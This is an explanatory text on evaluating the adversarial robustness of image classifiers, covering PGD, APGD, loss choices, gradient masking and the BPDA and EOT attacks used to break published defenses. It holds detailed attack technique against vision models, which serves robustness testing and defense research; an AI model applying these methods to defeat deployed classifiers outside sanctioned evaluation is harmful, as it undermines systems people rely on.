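An evaluator who used only FGSM would rank the second network as the most robust, although PGD fools it on every picture. The network even classifies FGSM pictures more accurately than unmodified ones. Mądry and colleagues explain that FGSM produces a very restricted set of changes, which the network can learn to recognize. Since FGSM uses the correct label to compute each change, the change can reveal that label. On the network trained with PGD, the two attacks differ by about 10 points. A one-step test may therefore be moderately wrong on one model and completely wrong on another, and the evaluator can't tell which without running the stronger attack.

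### How many steps, and how large

If the evaluator keeps the best picture found so far, more steps can't weaken the attack, but the gains shrink. On the CIFAR-10 network trained with PGD, accuracy was 50.0% after 7 steps and 45.8% after 20. Each step was 2 levels, so 7 steps can move a pixel at most 14 levels, less than the 16 from one side of the budget to the other. On the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, accuracy was 95.6% under FGSM, 93.2% after 40 steps and 91.8% after 100.

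The step size has to fit the number of steps. If the steps are too small, the search ends before it reaches the edge of the budget, and if they are too large, it keeps jumping over the best point. For some of their tests, Mądry and colleagues used 100 steps of 2.5ε/100. With ε = 8/255, each step is 0.2 color levels, which is possible because color values are continuous during the search. The steps total 20 levels, enough to cross the budget from any starting point and still move along its edge.

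No fixed step size suits every model. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, ran PGD on dozens of published defenses with step sizes of ε/10, ε/4 and 2ε, using 100 iterations and five restarts for each. On the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, the three sizes left accuracy at 44.93%, 44.83% and 46.46%, so the choice made little difference. On another defense, accuracy was 67.38%, 66.79% and 57.31%, so using only the usual small steps would have overstated robustness by about 10 points. On a third, accuracy was 1.89%, 1.89% and 9.67%, so the largest step gave the weakest attack.

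A step of 2ε is an odd choice because it moves every color value to one end of its allowed range, wherever it started, so the attack only tries corners of the allowed region. Croce and Hein compare this to an informed random search and suggest that it works best on defenses whose gradients mislead a more careful search.

### Restarts

PGD can miss an adversarial example that exists because of where it randomly starts. In the worked example, suppose it starts at (−0.5, 0.75) instead of (0, 0). Both slopes are negative, so the first step goes to (−0.25, 1). The slope in a is zero there, so a stops moving. The slope in b would still move b up, but b is already at its limit. The search stays there with a margin of 0.5, however many steps it has left. With very small steps, about 18% of random starts get stuck like this. Two independent starts both get stuck about 3% of the time.

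On real networks, evaluators run PGD from several random starts and count an image as misclassified if any run succeeds. On the MNIST network, 20 restarts lowered accuracy from 93.2% to 90.4% with 40 steps per run, and from 91.8% to 89.3% with 100. Restarts lowered accuracy more than longer runs did, but 20 runs of 40 steps need eight times as many gradients as one run of 100.

To study restarts, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points on each of five MNIST and CIFAR-10 images, continuing each run until the loss stopped rising. The runs ended about as far apart as expected for random points within the perturbation budget, yet their final losses were very similar, with no extreme outliers. The team conjectured that no attack using gradients of the loss would find points with much higher loss than PGD does, and therefore that a model robust to PGD is robust to all such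 attacks.

The experiment is good evidence that restarting the same attack adds little once the losses agree. It is weaker evidence for the conjecture, since every run used the same method and loss. Other attacks can find weaknesses that PGD misses, as happened with the MNIST network. An early version of *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* reported that this network, though trained for ℓ∞ changes, kept quite good accuracy under PGD even at an ℓ2 budget of 4.5, and interpreted this as significant resistance. The revised version withdraws that interpretation because a gradient-free attack showed that the network was far more brittle.

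### Choosing the loss

PGD usually maximizes cross-entropy, the loss from training. This choice has two weaknesses, and the more dramatic one concerns overconfident models. Write z for the logits and p for the probabilities. For the cat picture from the first section, the gradient of cross-entropy is

−(1 − p_cat) · gradient of z_cat + p_dog · gradient of z_dog + p_ship · gradient of z_ship

With logits of 2.0, 1.0 and −1.0, the three coefficients are about −0.29, 0.26 and 0.04. Multiplying all the logits by 200 doesn't change the model's answer on any picture, because the order of the logits stays the same. But the probability of dog falls to e^−200, or about 10^−87. Neural networks usually compute in single precision, which rounds such a small number to zero. The probability of cat becomes exactly 1 and all three coefficients become zero, so every slope is zero too. PGD then has no direction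 to follow and stays where it started.

Croce and Hein found a published CIFAR-10 defense for which nearly all the gradients of the loss were zero. Its clean accuracy is 81.30%, and PGD on the cross-entropy loss left it at 78.94% with every step size they tried. Dividing the logits by a constant, which doesn't change the model's answers, made the same attack far more effective.

The other weakness is that cross-entropy depends only on the probability of the correct class, while the attack succeeds only if a single wrong class overtakes it. With ten classes, a loss above 2.30 guarantees a wrong answer, because the correct class then has a probability below 10% and some other class must have more. A loss below 0.69 guarantees a correct answer, because the correct class has more than half the probability. Between those values, the answer can be right or wrong. *SDM* (Liu, Hu and colleagues,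 2026) gives an example with two altered versions of one picture. In the first, the correct class has a probability of 30% and the best wrong class 20%, so the attack fails with a loss of 1.20. In the second, the correct class has 35% and a wrong class 57%, so the attack succeeds with a loss of 1.06. An attack that maximizes cross-entropy would choose the first version because its loss is higher, even though only the second fools the model.

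Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner proposed a loss that avoids both problems. It is the negative of the margin:

margin loss = (highest wrong logit) − (correct logit)

The margin loss is positive exactly when the model is wrong. In the example from Liu and colleagues, it is −0.40 for the version the model classifies correctly and +0.50 for the version it misclassifies, so it ranks the two correctly. Its gradient is the difference between the gradients of two logits, and it doesn't contain the probabilities that vanish when the model is overconfident. On the defense with vanishing gradients, PGD with the margin loss left accuracy between 40.21% and 42.30%, depending on the settings.

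The margin loss still grows and shrinks with the scale of the logits, so an extreme scale could in principle cause trouble again. Croce and Hein therefore divide it by another difference between logits. Their difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss is

DLR loss = (highest wrong logit − correct logit) / (highest logit − third-highest logit)

For the cat picture this gives (1 − 2) / (2 + 1), or about −0.33, and multiplying the logits by 200 doesn't change this value. When the attack moves the logits to 1.4 for cat and 1.6 for dog, with ship still at −1.0, the DLR loss rises to +0.08.

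The best loss depends on the model. On the defense with the vanishing slopes, the simpler margin loss worked better than the DLR loss, which left accuracy at 44.45% or more when used with PGD, and at 57.45% in one setting. But in Croce and Hein's ℓ∞ comparison of 43 models, the margin loss was up to 21 points worse than the DLR loss and never more than 5 points better. Cross-entropy worked best on the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, where its best PGD run left accuracy at 44.81%, compared with 45.77% for the margin loss and 46.30% for the DLR loss. It is therefore safer to evaluate a model with more than one loss than with only the one that works best on average.

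An attacker who wants any wrong answer can also target the wrong classes one at a time. An untargeted attack pushes toward whichever wrong class currently has the highest logit, so it may switch away from a class that would have produced an error if targeted throughout. For a target class t, the numerator of the DLR fraction becomes the logit of t minus the correct logit. Croce and Hein also change the denominator, replacing the third-highest logit with the average of the third- and fourth-highest. Without this change, if t had the third-highest logit and the model still gave the correct answer, the numerator would be the negative of the denominator, so the loss would stay at −1 and its gradient would be zero.

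In their tests on 36 models for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, runs against nine target classes lowered accuracy more than untargeted runs did on 35 of the models. (CIFAR-100 has pictures like those of CIFAR-10 but 100 classes.) The largest difference was 12.48 points, on a defense with 48.41% accuracy under the untargeted attack and 35.93% under the targeted one. The targeted attack had nine runs per image and the untargeted one had five, which somewhat favors the targeted attack, but a few extra restarts rarely account for a 12-point difference.

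### An attack that sets its own step size

Croce and Hein designed Auto-PGD (APGD) so that the evaluator chooses only the number of steps and the loss. APGD starts with a large step of 2ε, or 16/255 when ε = 8/255, and halves the step when progress slows. It searches the whole range of allowed perturbations early in the run and later refines the best point it has found.

APGD reviews its progress at fixed checkpoints. In a run of 100 steps they come after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99, so reviews become more frequent as the run goes on. At each checkpoint APGD halves the step size if either of these conditions holds:

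- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
- The step size did not change at the last checkpoint, and the highest loss so far has not improved since then.

The first condition detects a search that keeps overshooting. The second detects a search that cycles, where many steps raise the loss but only make up for earlier drops. After each halving of the step size, the search returns to the point with the highest loss so far. APGD also uses momentum, so each move combines three quarters of the new step with a quarter of the previous move. This smooths the path while the steps are large.

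To test the rule, Croce and Hein ran PGD with momentum for 1,000 steps at seven fixed step sizes, from ε/100 to 2ε, on robust MNIST and CIFAR-10 models. At every step size, the fixed-step runs tended to level off early, at a lower loss than APGD reached. When APGD is given more steps, it explores for longer, so the loss rises more slowly at first but ends higher.

APGD lowers measured accuracy slightly further than PGD does. In the comparison of 43 models, it did better than the best of six PGD variants on 32 models with cross-entropy, 37 with the margin loss and 35 with the DLR loss. The table gives the average accuracy remaining under APGD and under the PGD variant that was most often the strongest.

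| Loss | PGD with momentum, step ε/4 | APGD |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cross-entropy | 54.84% | 54.00% |
| Margin | 50.42% | 49.46% |
| DLR | 50.47% | 48.53% |

Changing the loss lowered average robust accuracy by four or five points, while changing the step rule lowered it by one or two. Much of the effect of the loss came from a few models with vanishing gradients. The main benefit of APGD is that evaluators no longer have to choose a step size for each defense, which they can easily get wrong or leave at a setting that makes their own model look more robust. Where PGD beat APGD, its best step size was usually 2ε. On one such defense, PGD with that step size left 57.31% accuracy and APGD left 62.03%. Two versions of APGD make up half of the AutoAttack suite.

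### Reading a convergence curve

A convergence curve plots the loss, or the remaining accuracy, against the number of steps. If accuracy is still falling at the last step, the attack stopped too early and the reported accuracy is too high. If the current loss swings up and down without rising overall, the steps are probably too large. A plot of the best loss so far hides these swings, so it helps to plot the current loss as well.

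A curve that ends flat is harder to read, because it shows only that more steps of the same kind won't help. In the worked example, the successful run has margins of 0.60, 0.48, 0.35, 0.16, −0.10, −0.20 and −0.30, then stays at −0.30. The stuck run starts at 0.59, falls to 0.50 and stays there. Both curves end flat, but only the first run has found the lowest margin. To check for this, the evaluator can change the start, the step size or the loss and see whether the curve levels off at the same height. If every variation ends at about the same accuracy, that figure is more credible, though all of them may still share a fault such as a misleading gradient.

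This is also why the number of steps is a poor measure of an attack's strength. PGD with a poor step size may stop improving after 20 steps, in which case running it for 1,000 steps tests a defense little more than running it for 20.

### What an evaluation costs

Each step of PGD or APGD takes one forward pass through the network, which computes the logits and the loss, and one backward pass, which computes the gradient. The number of pairs of passes per image is therefore the number of steps times the number of restarts times the number of losses or targets. FGSM takes one pair, a 100-step attack with five restarts takes 500, and a 100-step attack on nine targets takes 900. The strongest attack that Mądry and colleagues ran on MNIST, with 100 steps and 20 restarts, takes 2,000.

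At 500 pairs of passes per image, the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10 require 5 million pairs. Evaluators can avoid many of these by starting each run with only the images the model still classifies correctly. Suppose a model classifies 8,700 images correctly before the attack and 4,600 after the first run of 100 steps. The first run takes 870,000 pairs and the other four take at most 1.84 million, so the total is at most about 2.7 million. The saving is smallest for the most robust models, because they still classify most images correctly when the last run begins.

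### What newer attacks gain

APGD dates from 2020, and papers on later attacks claim better results from the same number of passes. Liu and colleagues published one such attack, Sequential Difference Maximization (SDM), as a preprint in May 2026. It addresses pictures that reach a high cross-entropy but still fail to fool the model. Liu and colleagues found 190 CIFAR-10 images on which PGD failed against one network while an attack with the margin loss succeeded. On average, PGD's pictures had a higher cross-entropy than those from the margin-loss attack. SDM failed on only 20 of the 190 images.

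SDM divides its steps into stages. The first stage lowers the probability of the correct class, much as PGD does. Later stages widen the gap between the most probable wrong class and the correct one, and lower the probabilities of other classes so that more of the total probability goes to a single wrong class. A run of 100 steps has two cycles of five stages, with ten steps in each stage.

In the main ℓ∞ tests, SDM ran for 500 steps and APGD ran ten restarts of 50 steps each, so the two used about the same number of passes. On four adversarially trained versions of a CIFAR-10 network, SDM made the model misclassify 54.3% of test images on average, compared with 50.1% for APGD and 49.3% for PGD. On six ImageNet models of different designs, with 100 steps, SDM beat APGD by only 1.2 points.

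The loss may explain a good part of SDM's 4.2-point lead. PGD with the margin loss reached 52.5% on the same four CIFAR-10 networks, which reduces the lead to 1.8 points. PGD with this loss also beat APGD in 21 of the 24 combinations of network, dataset and defense in the ℓ∞ tests. Liu and colleagues do not report APGD with the DLR loss on its own, which would be the most informative comparison. Their figures show APGD slightly ahead of SDM on CIFAR-10 at budgets of 16/255 and above, although they claim that SDM has the highest success rate at every budget.

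SDM's clearest advantage is its speed. On one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, 10 steps of SDM caused the model to misclassify 56.87% of the images, compared with 56.55% for 500 steps of PGD. With 20 steps SDM reached 58.34%, ahead of APGD's 57.28% with a total of 500 steps. Further steps added little, with SDM reaching 58.65% at 50 steps and 58.79% at 500. Across eight CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 models, SDM was on average a quarter of a percentage point weaker than the full AutoAttack suite, but needed only 15% to 20% of the computation. Replacing APGD with SDM in the suite made it 0.4 points stronger.

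SDM's developers produced these results themselves, and they chose how to divide the attack into cycles, stages and steps by testing on some of the same networks and defenses used in their comparison. They acknowledge that the settings are based on experience and may need adjusting for new architectures or datasets, which is the kind of manual tuning that APGD was meant to remove.

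## Checking whether the attack failed or the model held

A robust accuracy figure looks the same whether the model held or the attack failed, so the evaluator has to examine the search itself.

A common reason for a failed search is gradient masking, meaning the model's gradients don't point to adversarial examples that exist nearby. Carlini and colleagues note that masking can defeat a gradient-based attack without removing any adversarial examples. The CIFAR-10 network trained on FGSM pictures, which withstood FGSM but not PGD, fits this description. Carlini explains that such a network learns to make the gradient point the wrong way close to the original picture and changes nothing farther out.

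### Three ways to lose the gradient

That network's gradient became misleading during training. Other defenses have designs that make gradient masking unavoidable, which Athalye and colleagues call obfuscated gradients. They distinguish three kinds by cause and found at least one in seven of the nine defenses they examined.

Shattered gradients are missing or wrong because part of the defense is not differentiable or is numerically unstable. Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces each color value between 0 and 1 with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.68 becomes 1111110000 because it exceeds the first six thresholds, 0.1 to 0.6. A tiny increase leaves the code unchanged, so the gradient is exactly zero. But a budget of 8/255, or about 0.03, allows the attacker to raise the value to 0.71, where the seventh digit becomes a one. The attacker can therefore change the code the network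 receives even though the gradient is zero. The overconfident model in the previous section also has shattered gradients, because the computer rounded them to zero.

Defenses that draw random numbers while classifying produce stochastic gradients. Suppose the slope for one color value is +5 on half the draws and −3 on the other half. The average slope is +1, so raising the value raises the loss on average. PGD uses only the sign of the slope from a single draw, so it moves the value up and down equally often and makes no net progress on average. Stochastic activation pruning, which sets randomly chosen neurons to zero on each run, has gradients of this kind, and its designers tested it only with a single gradient step.

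Vanishing and exploding gradients come from very deep computations, such as a defense that feeds a network's output back into it many times. The chain rule multiplies the slopes of all the rounds. If each of 200 rounds halves the slope, the result is about 10^−60, and if each doubles it, about 10^60, both outside the range of single-precision numbers. PixelDefend, which replaces each picture with a more probable one nearby before classification, has this problem. Its designers dismissed an attack through the whole system because of vanishing gradients and the amount of computation required, and claimed 46% accuracy. Athalye and colleagues reduced accuracy to 9% with such an attack.

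The remedies are to compute gradients through a smooth approximation of the component that causes the problem (BPDA) or to average gradients over many random draws (EOT). The next section explains both.

### Warning signs

A multi-step attack can do everything a one-step attack can, so PGD should lower accuracy at least as much as FGSM does. If it doesn't, PGD's search is probably stuck or its step size is wrong.

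A white-box attacker can also run every black-box attack. If a black-box attack does better than the gradient-based one, the gradient was probably misleading. Thermometer encoding combined with adversarial training had a reported accuracy of 80% under its designers' white-box attack. Adversarial images made against an ordinary adversarially trained model, without any gradient from the defended model, reduced accuracy to 67%. Athalye and colleagues later reduced it further, to 30%. When a black-box attack does better, Carlini recommends checking whether the images on which only that attack succeeded have anything in common.

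Random search is the crudest black-box attack and much weaker than a gradient attack, so if the gradient attack finds no adversarial example, 100,000 random pictures within the budget should not include one either. Carlini would run this check on about a hundred images, with a few hundred thousand samples each.

Evaluators can also check the attack by raising its budget. Every picture within a small budget is also within a larger one, so a much larger budget should make the attack much more successful. With no limit, the attacker can replace a picture of a cat with one of a truck, so accuracy should fall to zero. If accuracy stays at 20%, the attack has failed on images that certainly have adversarial examples.

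The remaining sign is a convergence curve that shows accuracy still falling at the last step. Carlini writes that he has always seen attacks on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 converge in under 1,000 steps.

### A clean checklist can mislead

Athalye and colleagues warned that their list of signs might not cover every case of gradient masking, but defense papers began to use it as proof that there was no masking. *Stylized Adversarial Defense* (2020), for instance, presents three of the checks as evidence that its model does not mask gradients. In one check, the model's accuracy on adversarial images made against other models was between 81.6% and 91.5%, higher than under white-box attack. This is weak evidence, because a poor black-box attack will do worse than the white-box attack whether or not the gradients are masked.

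Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) give a counterexample in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*. They studied parametric noise injection, which adds random noise inside a network, usually to its weights, and learns during training how strong the noise should be. They adversarially trained networks with and without it on ImageNet. On 100 classes with ε = 4/255, a network without noise kept 50.94% accuracy under ten-step PGD, and one with noise on the weights kept 60.60%. When the attack averaged each gradient over 25 draws of the noise, the noisy network's accuracy fell to 44.50%, so the noise had made the network less robust. All 16 noisy versions they tested were more accurate than their baseline under plain PGD but less accurate than it when the attack averaged gradients.

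Popovic and colleagues rely on the paper that introduced this defense for the claim that it shows none of the five signs on Athalye and colleagues' list. Their own results confirm only that ten-step PGD beats FGSM. The example still undermines treating a clean checklist as proof of robustness, because averaging the gradient exposed what the checks had missed.

Most of the checks also give only a yes-or-no answer. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) treats gradient masking as a matter of degree and proposes several metrics for comparing its strength across networks.

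### Testing the attack on a known answer

The unlimited-budget check works because adversarial examples certainly exist, but it tests the attack far from the original picture. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, found a way to guarantee one within the normal budget. They call their method a unit test, after the software practice of checking one component on a case with a known answer. For each image, it works as follows:

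1. Keep every layer of the defended network except the last, which turns the network's internal features into logits.
2. Draw 999 random pictures inside the budget, add the original picture, and label all of them 0.
3. Draw one random picture at a corner of the budget, where every color value has moved by the full ε, and label it 1.
4. Train a new last layer, with two classes, that separates the two groups perfectly. If this is impossible, skip the image.
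5. Run the original attack on the rebuilt network and record whether it finds a picture within the budget that the network labels 1.

The corner picture is an adversarial example by construction. The earlier layers are unchanged, so if they mask the gradient in the original network, they should also mask it in the rebuilt one. Zimmermann and colleagues also scale the new layer so that its logits have the same range as the original layer's, because some attacks fail on very large or very small logits.

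An attack's test score is the share of images on which it succeeds, and it needs at least 0.95 to pass. A high score means little if the test is too easy, so Zimmermann and colleagues also try 200 random pictures from inside the budget and 200 from its corners. If these succeed often, almost any attack would pass. The evaluator can make the test harder by adding more pictures labeled 0 or by moving the decision boundary closer to the planted picture. But if the test becomes harder than attacking the real defense, even a good attack may fail. The recommended procedure is to start with the hardest version and ease it until the attack almost always succeeds, then check that random search still does much worse.

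Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to the original evaluations of 13 published defenses, using 512 CIFAR-10 images. Eleven evaluations failed. Other researchers had already broken nine of those defenses, and Zimmermann and colleagues broke the other two. One of these two was a training method by Sarkar and colleagues, whose attack scored 0.04 on the test. Their evaluation code had left batch normalization, which rescales values inside the network, in a mode that changed the model's behavior during the attack. Fixing this and using 75 PGD steps instead of 20 raised the score to 1.0 and reduced robust accuracy from 60.15% to 1% or less.

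The other newly broken defense used a detector that rejects suspicious pictures. For such defenses, the test must plant a picture that the detector accepts. An attack that ignores the detector could still pass, since the detector may reject few pictures in the rebuilt task. Zimmermann and colleagues therefore repeat the test with the detector's decisions reversed, and the attack has to pass both versions. The original attack, which ignored the detector, scored 0.26 and 0.63. An attack that targeted both the classifier and the detector scored 0.99 and reduced robust accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

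Two flawed evaluations passed the unit test. In one, the attack worked properly, but the evaluators had aimed it away from the model's predicted label instead of away from the correct label. On images that the model misclassified, the attack sometimes corrected the mistake. The unit test can't detect this error, because the rebuilt network always classifies the original picture correctly. In the other, random search succeeded on more than 75% of images, even with 9,999 pictures labeled 0, so the test was too easy to be informative.

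A failed test does not prove that the model is vulnerable. Zimmermann and colleagues compare an evaluation to a mathematical proof, which a critic can reject by finding a faulty line without disproving the theorem. Four of the later attacks that had broken defenses in their sample also failed the test, which suggests that even stronger attacks exist. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2024) later reported that a newer defense's original evaluation passed the test only 60% of the time.

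### Monitoring the attack as it runs

The unit test shows that an attack is too weak but not why. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) provides six automatic checks, each with a suggested repair.

| Indicator | Condition that triggers it | Repair |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unavailable gradients | The gradient is zero or the program cannot compute it | Use a smooth stand-in |
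| Unstable predictions | The loss differs by 10% or more, on average, at 100 random points very close to the picture | Average over random draws |
| Silent success | The attack found an adversarial example but returned a later picture that is not one | Keep the best picture found |
| Incomplete optimization | The last ten steps produced at least 1% of the total improvement in the loss | Use more or larger steps |
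| Transfer failure | The picture fools the simplified model that the attacker used, but not the full defense | Attack the full defense |
| Unconstrained attack failure | The attack fails even without a budget | Change the loss |

Before the main attack, the evaluator checks a few images for unavailable gradients and unstable predictions, since either fault would make a full run pointless. The next three indicators use the results of the main attack. If none of them triggers and the attack still fails, the evaluator repeats it without a perturbation budget.

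A silent success occurs when an attack finds an adversarial example but, because of a programming error, doesn't return it. Pintor and colleagues found this error in the PGD code of the four most widely used attack libraries, which returned the last image of a run instead of the best one. Many published evaluations may therefore have discarded adversarial examples that their attacks had found.

They tested the indicators on seven defenses with flawed evaluations, using 100 images for each.

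| Defense | Indicators triggered | Original accuracy | After repairs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Defensive distillation | Unavailable gradients, unconstrained failure | 95% | 1% |
| k-winners-take-all | Unstable predictions, silent success, incomplete optimization, unconstrained failure | 67% | 9% |
| Random input transformations | Unstable predictions, silent success, incomplete optimization | 32% | 0% |
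| Ensemble diversity | Incomplete optimization, unconstrained failure | 48% | 0% |
| Detector based on nearby decisions | Incomplete optimization, unconstrained failure | 77% | 1% |
| JPEG compression | Transfer failure | 74% | 1% |
| Deep neural rejection | Incomplete optimization, unconstrained failure | 75% | 3% |

No indicator triggered on an undefended network with 0% robust accuracy or on an adversarially trained one with 48%. This is encouraging, but two sound evaluations are too few to estimate how often the indicators give false alarms. Pintor and colleagues chose most of the flawed evaluations because earlier work had exposed them, so the study is better evidence that the indicators recognize known faults than that they find new ones. The exception is deep neural rejection, which nobody had broken before.

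The results are harder to interpret for six other published models with high reported robustness. APGD without a budget failed on two to five of ten images for five of the models, and on all ten for the sixth. Pintor and colleagues conclude that these evaluations are unreliable. This conclusion is somewhat too strong, because a search can get stuck far from the original picture and still work well within 8/255. The failures are a good reason to try other losses on these models, but they don't show that the reported accuracies are wrong.

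### Plotting the loss surface

A plot of the loss around one picture can show why a gradient search gets stuck. Zhang and colleagues choose two directions from the original picture x, where d₁ points toward an adversarial example and d₂ is a random direction at right angles to it. They then compute

loss(x + α·d₁ + β·d₂)

for many values of α and β and draw the result as the height of a surface. If the surface slopes steadily toward the adversarial example, small steps can follow it. On a surface full of spikes, the slope at one point says little about the loss a short distance away.

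The "ensemble everything everywhere" defense makes several randomly altered copies of a picture at different resolutions and combines predictions from several layers of the network. Its loss surface was extremely spiky. When Zhang and colleagues used the same random numbers for every point, the surface became much smoother, which showed that randomness was the main cause of the spikes. One significant dip remained where a search could get stuck. Averaging the loss over many random draws also made the surface more stable, leaving only small spikes, so they concluded that an attack would need to average the loss too.

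Such a plot covers only two directions out of 3,072 for a CIFAR-10 picture. Spikes are good evidence of a problem, but a smooth surface may only mean that the evaluator picked two directions that don't reveal it. The method also needs an adversarial example to set d₁. If no attack has found one, the evaluator can use the direction in which a failed attack moved, but the plot may then miss the region that matters.

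### Gradients that look meaningful

The same defense came with a more intuitive argument for its robustness. Its designers started from a blank image and ran an unlimited attack toward a class such as "cat", which produced recognizable cat-like features. Attacks on ordinary networks tend to produce what looks like noise, while many robust models have gradients that people can interpret. The images also suggested that the attack could follow the gradient successfully, which seemed to rule out masking.

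Many robust models have interpretable gradients, but interpretable gradients don't show that a model is robust. For example, a linear classifier's gradient is its weights, so if the weights look like a cat, the gradient looks like a cat for every input. Many tiny changes to the input can still add up to a wrong answer. The appearance of the gradient shows which features affect the score, but not how large a change the attacker needs.

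The unlimited attack also tests something different from robust accuracy. Over a long search, random errors in the gradient can cancel out and leave a recognizable shape, even if those errors stop a standard attack from finding adversarial examples within 8/255. Zhang and colleagues used a tailored attack to reduce the defense's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 62% to 11%. Some of the changes they found were interpretable, such as dog-like features on a cat. They mention an earlier defense, ME-Net, that also had interpretable gradients but little robustness.

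### When every check passes

The unsuccessful PGD run in the previous section's worked example would trigger none of the six indicators. The gradient exists and changes smoothly, the run has converged, and the attacker used no simplified model. The attack also succeeds without a budget. It raises b past 1, where the slope along a becomes positive, so a starts to fall and the margin drops below zero at (−1, 2). Within the budget, the run stays stuck and misses the adversarial examples near (1, −1). Random search would find these easily because they fill about 3% of the allowed area. With 3,072 color values instead of two, adversarial examples can fill such a small share of the allowed region that random search would almost never find one.

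Pintor and colleagues make the same point about software tests, which can confirm that known faults are absent but not that a program has no faults. Zimmermann and colleagues call their test a necessary condition. An attack that finds the planted example may still miss adversarial examples in the original model, which has a different last layer and may be harder to search. Passing every check makes a robustness figure more credible, but it is still an upper bound on the model's true robustness.

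## Adapting the attack to the defense

When an attack fails one of these checks, the repair usually depends on the defense and may involve a different loss or another way to compute the gradient. Athalye and colleagues define an adaptive attack as one that the attacker constructs after the defense is completely specified, using knowledge of the defense and restricted only by the threat model. If the designers respond by changing the defense, the old attack is poor evidence about the new version, and someone has to design another. Athalye and colleagues compare the last adaptive attack of an evaluation to testing a model on held-out data after its developers have made all their choices.

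An attack is adaptive when researchers choose or design it for the specific defense they are testing. APGD adjusts its step size as it runs, and a black-box attack chooses each query based on the model's earlier outputs, but neither is adaptive in this sense because both run the same program against every model. PGD with 10,000 steps isn't adaptive either, unless someone has considered whether its gradient and loss suit the defense. An attack designed for one defense stops being adaptive when researchers reuse it unchanged on another. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) found this mistake in many papers.

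### From the description to the attack

Tramèr and colleagues describe how they attacked thirteen defenses, including the attempts that failed. Their procedure comes down to roughly these steps:

1. Read the paper and the code, and work out how the defense turns a picture into an answer.
2. Find the part that carries the claimed robustness.
3. Choose an objective whose success implies a real misclassification.
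4. Optimize it with an attack as close as possible to plain PGD, and add complications only if that fails.
5. Run the resulting pictures through the unmodified defense, and count only those that fool it.

One of the thirteen defenses shows how the second step saves work. It combines three networks, random sampling, four scoring terms per class and a detector. Tramèr and colleagues compared the terms and found that only one differed much between classes. PGD on that term alone reduced the classifier's accuracy to below 5% on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. They used 100 random samples per class to steady the gradient while searching for adversarial images, but tested the images on the original defense, which draws ten.

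The third step is easy to get wrong. Another defense has one detector per class and answers with the class whose detector gives the highest score. Its designers attacked it by maximizing the highest score among the wrong classes. Suppose a picture of a cat scores 3 on the cat detector and 1 on the dog detector. A change that raises every score by 5 increases the designers' objective from 1 to 6, but the answer is still cat because the scores are now 8 and 6. Even a perfect search for the maximum could therefore fail to change the answer. Tramèr and colleagues instead maximized the difference between a target class's score and the highest score among the other classes, and tried every wrong class as the target. Robust accuracy fell from 55% to 37%, with the detectors set to reject 5% of unmodified pictures.

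### Rounding the input, and BPDA

Some defenses try to erase small changes by rounding the color values before they reach the network. Suppose a defense rounds every value to the nearest multiple of 16, so that 98, 99 and 100 all become 96. The gradient is then zero, as with thermometer encoding, and PGD stays where it started. But an attacker with a budget of 8 levels can raise 99 to 105, which rounds to 112. The 6-level change in the file becomes a 16-level change in the network's input.

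Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) gives the attacker a usable gradient. The forward pass runs the real defense, including the rounding. On the backward pass, the attacker replaces the rounding with a smooth function that behaves similarly. Rounding returns roughly what it receives, so a good stand-in is the identity function, which returns its input unchanged and has a slope of 1. With g for the rounding step and f for the network, this gives

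gradient of f(g(x)) with respect to x ≈ gradient of f, computed at g(x)

The attacker computes the network's own gradient at the rounded picture and applies it to the unrounded one. If that gradient points toward a higher value for the example and each step is 2 levels, PGD moves it from 99 to 101, 103 and 105. The first two steps leave the network's input at 96, and the third changes it to 112. Because each step is only approximately right, BPDA often needs more steps than ordinary PGD.

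Using the smooth function in both the forward and backward passes amounts to attacking a model without the defense. Athalye and colleagues found this completely ineffective against PixelDefend and many times less effective than BPDA against thermometer encoding. Their smooth function for thermometer encoding replaces each digit, which jumps from 0 to 1 at its threshold, with a ramp that rises steadily from there. On a thermometer-encoded network without adversarial training, BPDA reduced accuracy to 0% at ε = 0.031, compared with 50% under the attack used by the defense's designers.

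The stand-in has to resemble the real component. ME-Net, a defense that deletes random pixels and reconstructs the picture, produces outputs on CIFAR-10 that are not close to its inputs. Tramèr and colleagues tried a more exact version of BPDA, which approximated only the reconstruction and kept the true gradient of the deletion, but it worked slightly worse than the cruder version. A more faithful gradient does not always give a stronger attack, so evaluators have to try both.

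### Random preprocessing, and EOT

A defense that changes the picture at random gives a different gradient on every run. Expectation over transformation (EOT) averages the gradient over n independent draws r₁ to rₙ:

average gradient = (1/n) · sum of the gradients of the loss for draws r₁ to rₙ

The slope of the earlier color value, +5 on half the draws and −3 on the other half, has a mean of +1 and a standard deviation of 4. The noise in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of draws, so averaging 100 draws reduces it tenfold.

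| Draws averaged | Noise in the slope | Chance that the sign is right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 4.0 | 50% |
| 10 | 1.3 | 83% |
| 100 | 0.4 | 99% |

A hundred draws take a hundred times as much computation as one, but an attacker can often use fewer because errors in separate steps partly cancel. Athalye and colleagues reduced the accuracy of stochastic activation pruning to 0% at ε = 0.031 with ten draws per step.

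Athalye and colleagues' attack on random resizing shows why an attack should draw new random transformations at every step. The defense enlarges a 299-pixel ImageNet picture to a random size of up to 330 pixels and places it at random in a 331-pixel frame, which allows about 12,500 combinations. Its designers attacked a small fixed set of combinations, which left the model with 32.8% accuracy, and dismissed a larger attack as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues found that the designers' attack had overfitted to its fixed set. EOT needs only a fresh sample of combinations at each step. It reduced accuracy to 0.0%, even though Athalye and colleagues counted a success only if the model misclassified the picture ten times out of ten.

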